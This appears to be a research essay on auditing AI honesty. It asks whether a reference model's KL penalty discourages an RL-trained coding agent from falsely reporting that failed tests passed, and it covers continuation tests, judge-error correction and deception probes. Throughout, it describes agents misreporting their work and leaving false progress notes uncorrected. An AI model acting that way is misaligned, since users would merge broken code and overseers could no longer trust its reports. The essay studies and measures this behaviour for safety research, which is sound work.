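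Newer experiments separate the effect of earlier text from that of instructions, but they measure accuracy or opinion rather than honesty. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models handled the length of the history better, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were continuing a pattern, as they do when a prompt contains worked examples.

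In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the conversation contained uncorrected wrong answers, performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%. Errors that the model would not have made itself also had an effect, which matters for an audit because the earlier text comes from the policy. The models also changed sides on controversial questions to match a stance attributed to them. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports the same tendency in moral judgments, where models more often endorsed a position they had first rejected if the prompt presented it as their own earlier view.

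*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output although they correct the same errors when someone else presents them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Forcing the model to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct many of these errors but did not start to on their own. A reference model that reliably spots a false report in a user's message might therefore repeat the same report when it appears in the model's own turn.

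None of these results measures how often a model lies. The coding agent's case is also easier than most of these tasks, because the context contains the test output that contradicts the false note.

The context can affect honesty even when it contains no lie. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. That training can produce much broader misbehaviour, including lying about facts. Common remedies, such as adding harmless training data, made the models look well behaved on simple questions and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. But the misbehaviour returned when the prompt contained cues from the original training. If some of a reference's training data has this effect, an honesty score from ordinary prompts could miss it, and the reference would misbehave when a policy reached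 states resembling that data.

### Training favours states where lying is cheap

The reference model's average dishonesty rate can rise even if its behavior in each state stays the same. The model may lie often in a few rare states, and training the policy may make those states common.

This follows from the earlier formula for the optimal policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves it for a single response, and it also holds for whole sessions when the agent's actions fully determine what happens next. Suppose that in a "tests failed" state s, a false report earns Δ more than an honest one and ends the session. Adding up the possible reports shows that the optimum multiplies the reference's probability of reaching s by a factor proportional to

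$$w(s)=1-q(s)+q(s)\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The factor grows with q. In a state where the reference readily lies, a policy can get the reward with a smaller KL penalty, so the optimal policy visits that state more often.

Suppose two kinds of "tests failed" state differ only in how the agent got there. The reference model lies 1% of the time in the familiar kind but 30% of the time in the odd kind, perhaps reached after an edit that fills the log with warnings.

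| | Dishonesty rate q | Share under the reference | Share at the optimum, Δ/β = 3 | Share at the optimum, Δ/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar states | 1% | 90% | 61% | 23% |
| Odd states | 30% | 10% | 39% | 77% |
| Reference's average dishonesty rate | | 3.9% | 12.2% | 23.3% |

*(All figures invented or calculated from invented ones.)*

The reference's average lying rate triples at the weaker incentive and rises sixfold at the stronger one, although its rate in each kind of state stays the same. As β falls further, the mix of failed-test states approaches the mix in the sessions where the reference lies.

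Rare states can matter even more if the reference is very honest elsewhere. Suppose that odd states make up one in a thousand of the reference's failed sessions and that the reference lies in 0.01% of the familiar ones. At Δ/β = 10, odd states would make up about two-thirds of the optimal policy's failed sessions. A test with 300 failed sessions from the reference would have a 74% chance of containing no odd states.

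The formula is only approximate when results depend partly on chance, because an agent can't choose the outcome of a test that fails at random. It also compares failed sessions only with one another. A session in which the tests pass has an even larger factor, e^(Δ/β), because the claim of success is then true and the reference makes it every time. For a policy to end up with more failed tests than the reference, as in the running example, passing them has to be difficult or have some drawback, which could result from a limit on the number of steps.

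Even without a KL penalty, the starting model affects which of several equally rewarded behaviours the policy learns. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the usual RL approach for language models) converges to the optimal policy closest in KL divergence to the starting model. That policy could leave the tests failing and claim success.

Both papers report results about reward and probability, and neither tests honesty. An audit could check for selection by sorting the failed-test states into kinds and comparing how often each kind occurs at the start and end of training. If the reference's dishonesty rate within each kind stays the same while its overall rate rises, the change in the mix of states explains the increase.

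### When the reference corrects the policy

Some evidence suggests that a reference model may stay honest in these states. A well-trained reference that reads a false progress note next to a log of failed tests may write that the note was wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B usually went back to telling the truth after lying, even though they were still under instructions to deceive. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may have trained them more toward solving the task than continuing the text, or leaving their earlier reasoning out of the history may have helped.

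Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' own turns that argued against the models' usual preferences, for example between independent and big-budget games. Some recent models often returned to their usual answer, in many cases without identifying the inserted text as foreign. A reference model could plausibly drop a policy's false claim in the same way, although these tests had low stakes and involved no lies.

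Developers may be able to encourage a reference model to correct earlier mistakes. Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations with planted mistakes, and these models did 43% to 60% better in misleading contexts than models given ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kinds of task. The planted mistakes were wrong answers, not lies, so it is unclear whether planting lies would teach a reference model to retract them.

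The reference can also be more honest in the policy's states. If training makes the policy a better programmer, there will be fewer failures to report. Suppose the policy's tests fail before only 4% of reports, and the reference lies in 10% of those states, twice its usual rate. The reference's dishonesty rate over all reports would then be 0.4%, compared with 1% when it works alone.

We can't tell from an honesty score on ordinary prompts which of these effects is stronger. A reference that retracts the policy's false notes and one that repeats them could get the same score, because an ordinary prompt contains no false note to retract.

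## Letting the reference model continue the policy's text

An auditor has to show a reference model some of the policy's false notes to find out how it reacts to them. In a *continuation test*, the auditor stops one of the policy's trajectories partway, gives the reference everything up to that point (the *prefix*), and scores what it writes next. No one appears to have published a continuation test of honesty, but in 2026 several groups used the test to measure accuracy while studying distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher).

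### The procedure

For honesty, the test has six steps:

1. Run the policy on its usual tasks, with the sampling settings used in training, and save every trajectory with its tool outputs.
2. Choose cut points where the policy is due to make a statement.
3. Give each prefix to the reference as if the reference had written the policy's turns itself.
4. Sample several continuations from each prefix.
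5. Score the first statement in each continuation under the audit's definition of dishonesty.
6. Record the trajectory, the position of the cut and the kind of state alongside each score.

Suppose the invented policy completes 200 coding sessions, and in 100 of them the tests have failed when the report is due. The reference writes ten reports from each of those prefixes, and 200 of the 1,000 reports claim that the tests passed. Its dishonesty rate in these states is 20%, as in the running example. The auditor should also check how the false reports are distributed, because two might come from every prefix, or all 200 might come from 20 prefixes where the reference lies every time. The rate is 20% either way, but in the second case the penalty does nothing to discourage lying in a fifth of the failed-test states.

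The KL penalty compares the two models on the exact tokens the policy wrote, so the prefix should contain those tokens, including any written reasoning and the markers between turns. Converting tokens to text and back can split the same words into different tokens. Ma, Liu and colleagues avoided this in the distillation experiments in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) by storing the exact tokens and the cut position for every prefix.

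The auditor should sample from the reference's unmodified probabilities, because the penalty normally uses those. Evaluators often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose a single token decides whether a report is honest, and the reference gives the dishonest token a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 0.7, that token would appear only 12% of the time. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, can remove the dishonest token entirely. At the common setting of 0.95, a dishonest token with a probability of 4% would never appear if the honest token had the other 96%.

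The cut should come before the statement begins. If the prefix ends with "All tests", the policy may already have started the lie, and the reference can do little except finish it. Accuracy tests have a similar problem when the prefix already contains the answer. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) describes a test in which students continue a teacher's solutions from prefixes that leave out at least the last 512 tokens, so they are unlikely to include the final answer. Cuts a few words into a statement are still worth measuring separately, because the penalty applies there too. For Cundy and Gleave's policy, a natural place to cut would be just after its stock opening.

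Some agents decide when to report, so the reference might keep debugging at a point where the policy would have stopped. The auditor should count those continuations separately, since they contain no report to score.

Step 5 counts only the reference's first statement because later ones depend on what the reference has done since the cut. If the reference works for another twenty steps, fixes the bug and truthfully reports success, it is reporting from a state the policy never reached. Letting the reference finish the session tests whether it can return to honest work after the policy's mistakes. Most of the distillation studies use this longer test because they score the final answer.

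### Restoring files and tools

A transcript is enough to continue a conversation, but a coding session also depends on files, installed packages, databases and running programs. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) models each tool output as a random draw that depends on the task, the history and the latest action. For the reference model to receive realistic outputs after it takes over, its tools must be in the state the policy left them in.

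Suppose the policy deleted a failing test early in the session, and the auditor gives the reference model the transcript with a fresh copy of the repository. If the reference model reruns the tests, the deleted test is back and fails. The reference model is then reporting on a situation that the policy never created.

The simplest remedy is to save a snapshot of the agent's whole working system at each possible cut point. The auditor could also start from a fresh copy, repeat the policy's recorded actions and check each output against the saved one. This second method can fail when an output depends on the time, a random number or an outside service. Neither method can undo what the agent has sent to a real website or mailbox, so the auditor needs simulated versions of those.

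If the reference only has to write the report, the auditor can skip all of this and forbid tool calls. Liao and colleagues use the same shortcut in training, where their student takes a single action after a recorded history and no tool executes it. In an audit, however, the shortcut could make the reference look less honest than it is, because it can't rerun the tests before reporting, as a careful reference might.

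### From imitation learning to distillation

Asking one agent what it would do in another agent's states is an idea from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a problem with training only on the expert's demonstrations. A learner that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it may keep making mistakes. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the limit is 25 mistakes.

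Their algorithm, DAgger (from "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached. It adds the expert's answers to the training data, retrains the learner on all the data so far, and repeats. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition.

The guarantee depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of its own states, its extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant. With u = 2, the limit in the example falls from 25 to 1. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run even with the expert in charge, u may be as large as T, and the limit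 is T²ε again.

The proof compares runs in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert finishes. Each run is a continuation test of the longer kind. An auditor can use the same method by plotting how often sessions end in a dishonest report against the step at which the reference took over. A sharp rise between two neighbouring takeover steps would identify the policy's action that made recovery difficult, such as writing a false progress note.

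DAgger takes the expert's answers as correct, but an audit has to check them. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that training on demonstrations alone can match methods such as DAgger if the expert is perfect and the loss is suitable. They then study an expert whose answers are corrupted with a fixed probability η. The number of examples needed to learn from that expert's demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the task, whereas the number needed when asking it about the learner's states grows only polynomially. The result assumes that the corruption is never worse than η in any state. If a reference becomes much less honest after reading the policy's text, a value of η measured on ordinary prompts would be too low.

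On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student writes a response, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, write the training loss as the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, summed over the states in the student's responses. This is the KL penalty with the teacher as the reference and no reward. A teacher that gives poor guidance on the student's text therefore closely parallels a reference that is dishonest on the policy's text. The parallel is weakest early in training, because a policy usually starts out identical to its reference, while a teacher is often a different model from the student.

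### How accuracy changes on another model's text

Zhang and colleagues took one student response to each problem in five sets of competition mathematics problems. They cut each response at several fractions of its length and had the teacher complete each prefix 16 times. Qwen3-4B completed prefixes from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size without the teacher's later training. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model completed prefixes from a similar model with 1.5 billion parameters.

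| Teacher | No prefix | 25% of the response | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.99% | 32.76% | 28.91% | 24.82% | 22.36% |
| Qwen3-4B after adaptation | 54.39% | 50.46% | 49.88% | 48.56% | 47.68% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 46.63% | 40.32% | 37.08% | 37.73% | 36.51% |
| DeepSeek 7B after adaptation | 49.14% | 44.80% | 43.36% | 44.34% | 43.83% |

*(Share of final answers that were correct, from Zhang and colleagues.)*

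Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by more than half when it continued the student's responses from the middle, and most of the drop came within the first quarter of the response. The DeepSeek teacher's accuracy fell by about ten points.

Zhang and colleagues then adapted each teacher with reinforcement learning. The teacher continued student prefixes cut at random points and earned a reward for reaching the correct answer. At the halfway cut, both teachers regained about two-thirds of what they had lost. The adapted teachers continued the same prefixes as the originals, so many of the problems that the originals failed were still solvable from those prefixes. Adaptation lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean prompts by 6.6 points but made it a better teacher. Its student reached 35.30%, compared with 31.52% for the original's student. A developer who compared the two versions of Qwen3-4B only on clean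 prompts would have chosen the worse teacher, although these figures come from single training runs without confidence intervals.

Ma and colleagues found a much smaller drop. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved 57.80% of problems when it started from scratch and 53.66% when it continued prefixes written by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, averaged over four cut points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on complete problems raised the teacher's accuracy from scratch to 61.60%, but its accuracy from the student's prefixes only to 54.15%. Training that improves a reference's honesty on ordinary prompts might also do little for its honesty on the policy's text.

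The two studies used different problems and models, so it is unclear why the sizes of the fall differ. The teacher in Zhang and colleagues' first pair may have been especially poor at continuing reasoning in a base model's style. If so, a reference model's results might get worse as training changes the policy's style.

Continuing a stronger model's text can also help a weaker model. *O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3-4B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B student on MATH500, where they scored 85.8% and 73.8% alone. As each model received longer prefixes from the other, the teacher's accuracy fell but the student's rose, so longer prefixes are not harmful in themselves. The students in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* also did better with a stronger model's opening.

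An audit could include this reverse test, in which the policy, a coding agent, writes the reports for the reference model's sessions. If it lies there as often as in its own sessions, the states it visits don't explain its lying. If it lies much less often, those states probably do explain it.

Averaging over all prefixes can hide a difference between good and bad ones. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated student responses by whether the final answer was correct. As the prefixes grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly on those from wrong responses but stayed stable or improved on those from correct ones. The teacher was the same model as the student with a reference solution added to its prompt, yet it often failed to reach the correct answer after a bad start. Harder problems probably produced more of the wrong responses, but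 that alone does not explain why accuracy fell further with longer prefixes of the same responses.

When testing honesty, the auditor could sort prefixes by whether they already contain a false statement. Sorting by whether the policy lied in its final report would be less useful, because that lie comes after the cut and so isn't in the prefix given to the reference model.

Liao and colleagues argue that a teacher's reliability also depends on the task and on how much the teacher and student differ. They compared ordinary on-policy distillation with a method that trains the student on prefixes recorded from the teacher, mostly early ones. In mathematics with a Python tool, the recorded prefixes raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student by 1.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the teacher. In search tasks, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. They conclude that the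 teachers stayed reliable on the student's search histories but were less reliable in mathematics, particularly when the two models differed greatly.

The evidence on the gap between models is mixed. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the smaller of two students gained more from recorded prefixes, as the argument predicts. But the 4-billion-parameter student gained less from them with that teacher than with one its own size. Liao and colleagues also inferred the teachers' reliability from how well the students learned, without having the teachers complete student trajectories.

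That inference is risky because a prefix can help a student by resembling the situations the student will face or by leading the teacher to give better guidance. Liao and colleagues' students learned best from the teacher's own prefixes, and prefixes from larger or stronger models made them worse. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports the opposite result for agents that work in a command-line terminal. The teacher, GLM-5.2, continued prefixes from four models. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, later solved 33.33% of tasks if it had written the prefixes itself and 29.21% if GLM-5.2 had. A continuation test avoids this ambiguity by scoring the teacher directly.

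All these experiments measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics and search. They show that a model's score on clean prompts can poorly predict how it performs on another model's text. They do not show that the model becomes less honest, because a teacher that builds on a student's wrong equation may believe its wrong answer.

An experiment with images comes closer to the coding agent's situation, since the teacher had evidence against the student's answer. In *Teach with Blinks*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a student questions about small details in pictures. The teacher was a copy of the student that was given an enlarged view of the relevant area. When the student had chosen a wrong option, the teacher preferred the same option 23% of the time before reading the student's response, and almost every time after reading all of it. Some of this is copying, because the full response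 contains the student's answer. But in cases where the teacher had at first chosen correctly, its average preference had already moved to the wrong option after a quarter of the response.

Again, these were errors of perception, and nobody tested whether the teacher knew the correct answer when it gave the wrong one. An auditor could still use the same comparison for sessions in which the policy has already made a false claim. The auditor would need to compare how often the reference repeats the claim with how often it makes the claim when given the same test log but no earlier claim.

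### Controls for length and difficulty

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have the teacher continue prefixes it had written itself. Their results therefore cannot fully separate the effect of who wrote the prefix from the effects of its length and of how difficult the rest of the problem had become.

An audit can report its main figure without separating these causes, because the penalty depends on q in the policy's states, whatever the reason for its value. The cause matters when a developer decides what to do about a high q. If the policy's wording misleads the reference, training the reference on such prefixes might help, as it did for accuracy. If the reference lies more in any long session, shorter sessions might work better. An audit should include three controls to tell such causes apart.

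The first is an own-prefix control. The reference works alone, the auditor cuts its sessions by the same rule, and a fresh copy of the reference continues them. If the rule depends only on what happened before the cut, each continued session is equivalent to an ordinary run, so the dishonesty rate must on average match the reference's usual rate. A mismatch larger than chance points to a fault in the test, such as a missing turn marker or a sandbox in the wrong condition.

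A model's average accuracy when continuing its own prefixes can differ from its accuracy on clean prompts if the cutting rule uses information from after the cut. Zhang and colleagues assume that the student's two accuracies are equal at every cut, and report that constant figure without measuring it. But they cut at a fraction of the finished response, whose length depends on how the response ends. For example, a model might give a short correct answer half the time and a long wrong one otherwise, with both starting with the same words. The first half of the short answer contains only the shared opening, so continuations from it succeed 50% of the time. The first half of the long answer already contains the mistake, so continuations from it always fail. The model's accuracy on its own prefixes is therefore 25%, although it scores 50% from scratch. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens,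 or whenever a test result arrives, avoids this false drop.

To control for prefix length, Lian and colleagues replaced the student's response with an equally long answer to another question. The teacher's shift towards the wrong option did not appear, so they concluded that the content of the prefix had caused it. This replacement works poorly for a coding session because text about unrelated files makes little sense before the final test log. The auditor could instead compare the policy's sessions with the reference's own sessions that have about as many tokens and tool calls. A similar comparison with prefixes from an unrelated model would show whether any unfamiliar text has the same effect, although the reference might distinguish the text from its own.

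A task-matched control uses the same tasks for both sets of prefixes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* follows this design with four datasets that differ only in the model that wrote the prefixes. For the coding agent, the auditor would run the reference repeatedly on the tasks where the policy's tests failed and keep the sessions where the reference's tests also failed.

| Prefixes given to the reference | Dishonesty rate in "tests failed" states |
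|---|---|
| Its own sessions, all tasks | 5% |
| Its own sessions, same tasks as the policy's | 9% |
| Its own sessions, same tasks and similar length | 11% |
| The policy's sessions | 20% |

*(All figures invented.)*

With these numbers, the choice of tasks accounts for 4 of the 15 percentage points between the first and last rows, and length accounts for another 2. The remaining 9 points come from something else in the policy's sessions, perhaps false progress notes or unusual edits. The auditor could correct the false notes, leave the rest of each prefix unchanged and run the test again. If the rate fell to 12%, the notes would account for most of those 9 points.

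Matching leaves out the policy's failed sessions on any task where the reference always passes the tests, because the reference has no failed session of its own to compare. Training may have changed the policy's behaviour most on these tasks. The auditor should therefore keep these sessions in the main figure and report how many there are and how often the reference lies when it continues them.

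## Scoring honesty in the continuations

The 20% in the last row of that table depends on which reports the auditor counts as dishonest and how often the judge makes mistakes. It also describes only part of how the reference treats lies, so an auditor should measure how often the reference lies in its continuations, the probability it assigns to the policy's lie, and how often it corrects a lie already in the text.

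### Three measurements

Suppose the policy ends a failed session by reporting "All 48 tests passed and the fix is ready to merge". The dishonesty rate q covers false reports in any wording, and sampling estimates it at 20% in the running example.

The probability of the policy's exact report needs no sampling. The auditor runs the reference once over the saved text and adds up the log-probabilities of the report's tokens. Suppose the total is −6.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2%. That is a hundred times smaller than q, because q adds up the probabilities of all the false reports:

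$$q(s)=\sum_{y\in L(s)}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\;\ge\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid s).$$

Here L(s) is the set of false reports and y* is the one the policy wrote. If the reference had a hundred equally likely ways to claim success, each would have a probability of 0.2%.

The KL penalty does use the probability of the exact report, so a developer might take the 0.2% as the better measure of the anchor's strength. But the log-ratio for a false report splits, much as the KL divergence did, into a term for how often the two models lie and a term for how they word their lies:

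$$\ln\frac{\pi(y^*\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid s)}=\ln\frac{p}{q}+\ln\frac{\pi(y^*\mid s,\text{lie})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*\mid s,\text{lie})}.$$

If the policy lies with probability p = 30% and the reference with probability q = 20%, ln(p/q) is only 0.41 nats. If the policy always lies in the same words, the wording term adds another 4.6 nats, but the policy can avoid this by varying its wording as the reference would, without lying any less. A low reference probability for the exact lie therefore doesn't show that the penalty discourages lying.

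The exact probability is still useful for rare lies. Ten samples from a prefix will almost never reveal a lie that the reference tells once in ten thousand reports, but the log-probabilities will. The auditor can also add up the reference's probabilities for many different false reports to get a lower bound on q. With 50 of the hundred equally likely wordings, the bound would be 10%, half the true value. If the bound is already above the developer's target, the auditor doesn't need to sample.

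The correction rate is the share of continuations in which the reference corrects a false claim the policy made earlier. It is defined only when the prefix contains such a claim.

### Before and after the policy's first lie

In a *pre-lie state*, the policy has said nothing false or has retracted any false claims it made. In a *post-lie state*, a false claim from the policy still stands. Suppose that 40 of the 100 failed-test prefixes contain a progress note claiming that the tests passed, and the reference's 1,000 reports divide as follows.

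| State | Reports | Falsely claims success | Reports the failure | Doesn't mention the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-lie (60 prefixes) | 600 | 60 (10%) | 540 (90%) | 0 |
| Post-lie (40 prefixes) | 400 | 140 (35%) | 160 (40%) | 100 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 700 (70%) | 100 (10%) |

*(All figures invented.)*

The overall rate of 20% describes neither kind of state. A policy that always lies has a KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats per report in the pre-lie states, but only 1.05 in the post-lie states, so the anchor in this example constrains a first lie much more strongly than a repeated one. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher similarly added less KL divergence per turn after its first few empty turns.

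The overall rate also depends on how often the policy lies. If the policy left false notes in 80 of the 100 failed sessions, the changed mix of states alone would raise the reference's overall rate to 30%.

The policy may leave false notes mostly in long or difficult sessions, so the difference between 10% and 35% could partly reflect the sessions themselves. Rerunning the 40 prefixes with the notes corrected, as described earlier, would isolate the effect of the notes.

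In Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, two of the six types of prompt resemble post-lie states. One asks the model to confirm a falsehood it has just generated, and the other asks it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Averaged over all models, no type accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. This is weak evidence that models are no more likely to lie in post-lie states than in others. However, every MASK prompt puts the model under pressure to lie, which may hide the effect of an earlier lie.

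### A reference that leaves a lie standing

In 100 of the post-lie reports, the reference model describes its code changes but does not mention the tests. These reports contain no false statements, but a user who read the progress note will still believe that the tests passed. It is hard to say whether the reference model has been dishonest.

Under several published definitions, the reference has not been dishonest. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods and record evasive answers separately. Xiao and colleagues also exclude omissions from their definition of an honesty bug. In addition, the reference did not write the note, even though the note appears in its own turn.

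Cundy and Gleave's dataset supports the opposite answer, because it includes omission as a type of lie. In an example they gave to the models generating the data, a robot coach has taught a dancer outdated choreography and recorded the mistake in its log. The dancer asks if there is anything else to know before the final rehearsal. In the deceptive answer, the coach says that nothing specific comes to mind. This leaves its earlier error uncorrected, much as the reference leaves the false note uncorrected.

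The definition of dishonesty can reverse the conclusion about the anchor. If silence counts as honest, the reference's dishonesty rate in post-lie states is 35%. A policy that never makes a false claim in those states has a minimum KL divergence of 0.43 nats from the reference, compared with 1.05 for one that always does, so the penalty favours honesty. If silence counts as dishonest, the rate is 60%. The minimum is then 0.51 nats for a policy that always leaves the false note uncorrected, by repeating it or saying nothing, and 0.92 for one that always reports the failure, so the penalty favours dishonesty even though the reference's behaviour is the same.

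The stricter definition seems better for a coding agent whose user acts on its progress notes, since the user may merge broken code in either case. An auditor should choose the definition before seeing the results and publish all three shares, so readers who prefer the other definition can recalculate the rate.

### Comparing a report with facts or beliefs

The test log is in the coding agent's context, so the auditor can compare the report with it directly. A program can read the test result, but the report's claim has to be interpreted, which a judge model can do. Ren and colleagues found judge models unreliable when asked directly whether an answer is dishonest. Their judge instead converts each answer into a value, and a program compares the values. For the coding agent, the judge would choose between "passed", "failed" and "no clear claim". It should see only the report when choosing,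 because a false progress note could influence its reading too.

The auditor cannot tell from facts in the context whether the reference misread the log, and needs some evidence of what the reference believes. Each of MASK's 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Most also include neutral questions about the same fact. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times to establish a consistent belief, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions.

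An auditor could adapt this by showing the reference only the test log and asking whether the tests passed. Suppose 30 of the 200 false reports come from logs that the reference also misreads when it sees them alone. Under the belief-based definition, its dishonesty rate falls from 20% to 17%. But showing the log without the session can't reveal whether the false note changed the reference's belief. The reference might read the log correctly when it sees it alone, yet say the tests passed when asked neutrally after the full session. In that case, the note may have misled it, or it may be repeating its lie.

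The neutral questions can also make a weak model look honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of the MASK examples, half the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was honest in only 13.9%, compared with 47.6% for Claude. In the other 73%, it evaded the question or held no consistent belief. A small or only pretrained reference could get a low dishonesty rate in the same way, so the auditor should report how often the reference had no consistent belief to contradict.

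On MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples when Ren and colleagues ran each prompt once, and at least once in 42.1% when they ran each prompt ten times. An audit that samples each prefix once will miss many prefixes from which the reference sometimes lies.

No clear successor to MASK seems to have appeared in 2026, but several groups have reused it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Code World Model an honesty score of around 45%, similar to most of the models it tested, and gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score of 88.3%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds questions about honesty after the model has answered. It reports that about 83% yielded to pressure, and that neither greater scale nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty.

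These scores come from single questions that people wrote, and it is unclear how well they predict behaviour over many steps. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no statistically significant relationship between the MASK scores of 12 vision-language models and how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the game permits deception, so a model that lies in it might still be honest elsewhere.

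MASK also gives a reason not to treat the accuracy results from distillation as results about honesty. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Ren and colleagues checked their automated pipeline against manual labels on 150 examples and found that they agreed 86.4% of the time. Cundy and Gleave report 91% agreement between GPT-4o and their own labels on 100 answers. When they rechecked the nine disagreements, they found that they had mislabelled three of the answers, so GPT-4o was probably right about 94 times.

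A single agreement figure is not enough to correct a measured rate. The auditor needs the hit rate h, which is the share of dishonest reports that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate f, which is the share of honest reports that it flags. If m is the share of all reports that the judge flags, then m = qh + (1 − q)f, and so

$$q=\frac{m-f}{h-f}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 220 of the reference model's 1,000 reports as dishonest. On a sample of reports with human labels, it catches 90% of the dishonest ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The corrected rate of dishonesty is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 20%.

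The error here is only two points, but it is larger when lies are rare. In the states that the reference reaches itself, it lies in 5% of its reports, but the same judge would flag 9.25% of them. Without the correction, the reference would appear to lie about 2.4 times as often in the policy's states as in its own, when it actually lies four times as often. If it lied in only 1% of its reports, about 85% of the flagged reports would be honest.

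The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of h and f. If the 5% came from 100 honest reports, its standard error would be about 2.2 points, which adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the corrected rate. Human labels are expensive, but the auditor needs separate sets for pre-lie and post-lie states, because a judge may make more mistakes on a report that agrees with a false note than on one that stands alone.

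The reference can provide a rough check on the judge. After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked it whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the pipeline in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers. An auditor could ask the reference the same question after its report, although a model that is keeping up a lie might deny having lied.

### Reading the model's activations

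Another option is a probe on the model's internal activations, like the lie detector that Cundy and Gleave trained on answers from their own dataset. It caught about 68% of lies at a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%. Low false alarm rates are valuable when lies are rare. If 1% of answers were lies, about 87% of the answers flagged at the 0.1% setting would be lies, compared with 15% for the judge above.

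Those figures may not hold for other kinds of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They tested the probes on ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B and scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

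The standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. On the MASK examples about well-known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. On examples where the model had to confirm an earlier falsehood, it scored 0.565. A probe for a matching kind of deception scored 0.727 on those examples, but Natarajan and colleagues picked it after seeing the results, and the ranking of the probes was unstable when they split this dataset in half.

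In post-lie states, a probe might wrongly flag a reference for contradicting the policy's false note. The standard probe made a similar error when a prompt instructed the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A reference that contradicts the false note also departs from what the context calls for.

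Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself were nearly perfect on nine of the ten datasets. An auditor who wants to use a probe should therefore train it on labelled continuations from the audit. Natarajan and colleagues did not test agents that use tools over many steps, so it is unclear how well even a probe trained this way would work for the coding agent.

### When the reference notices foreign text

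A *prefill* is text inserted into a model's own turn. The policy's text is a prefill for the reference, which may behave differently if it detects that it did not write the text.

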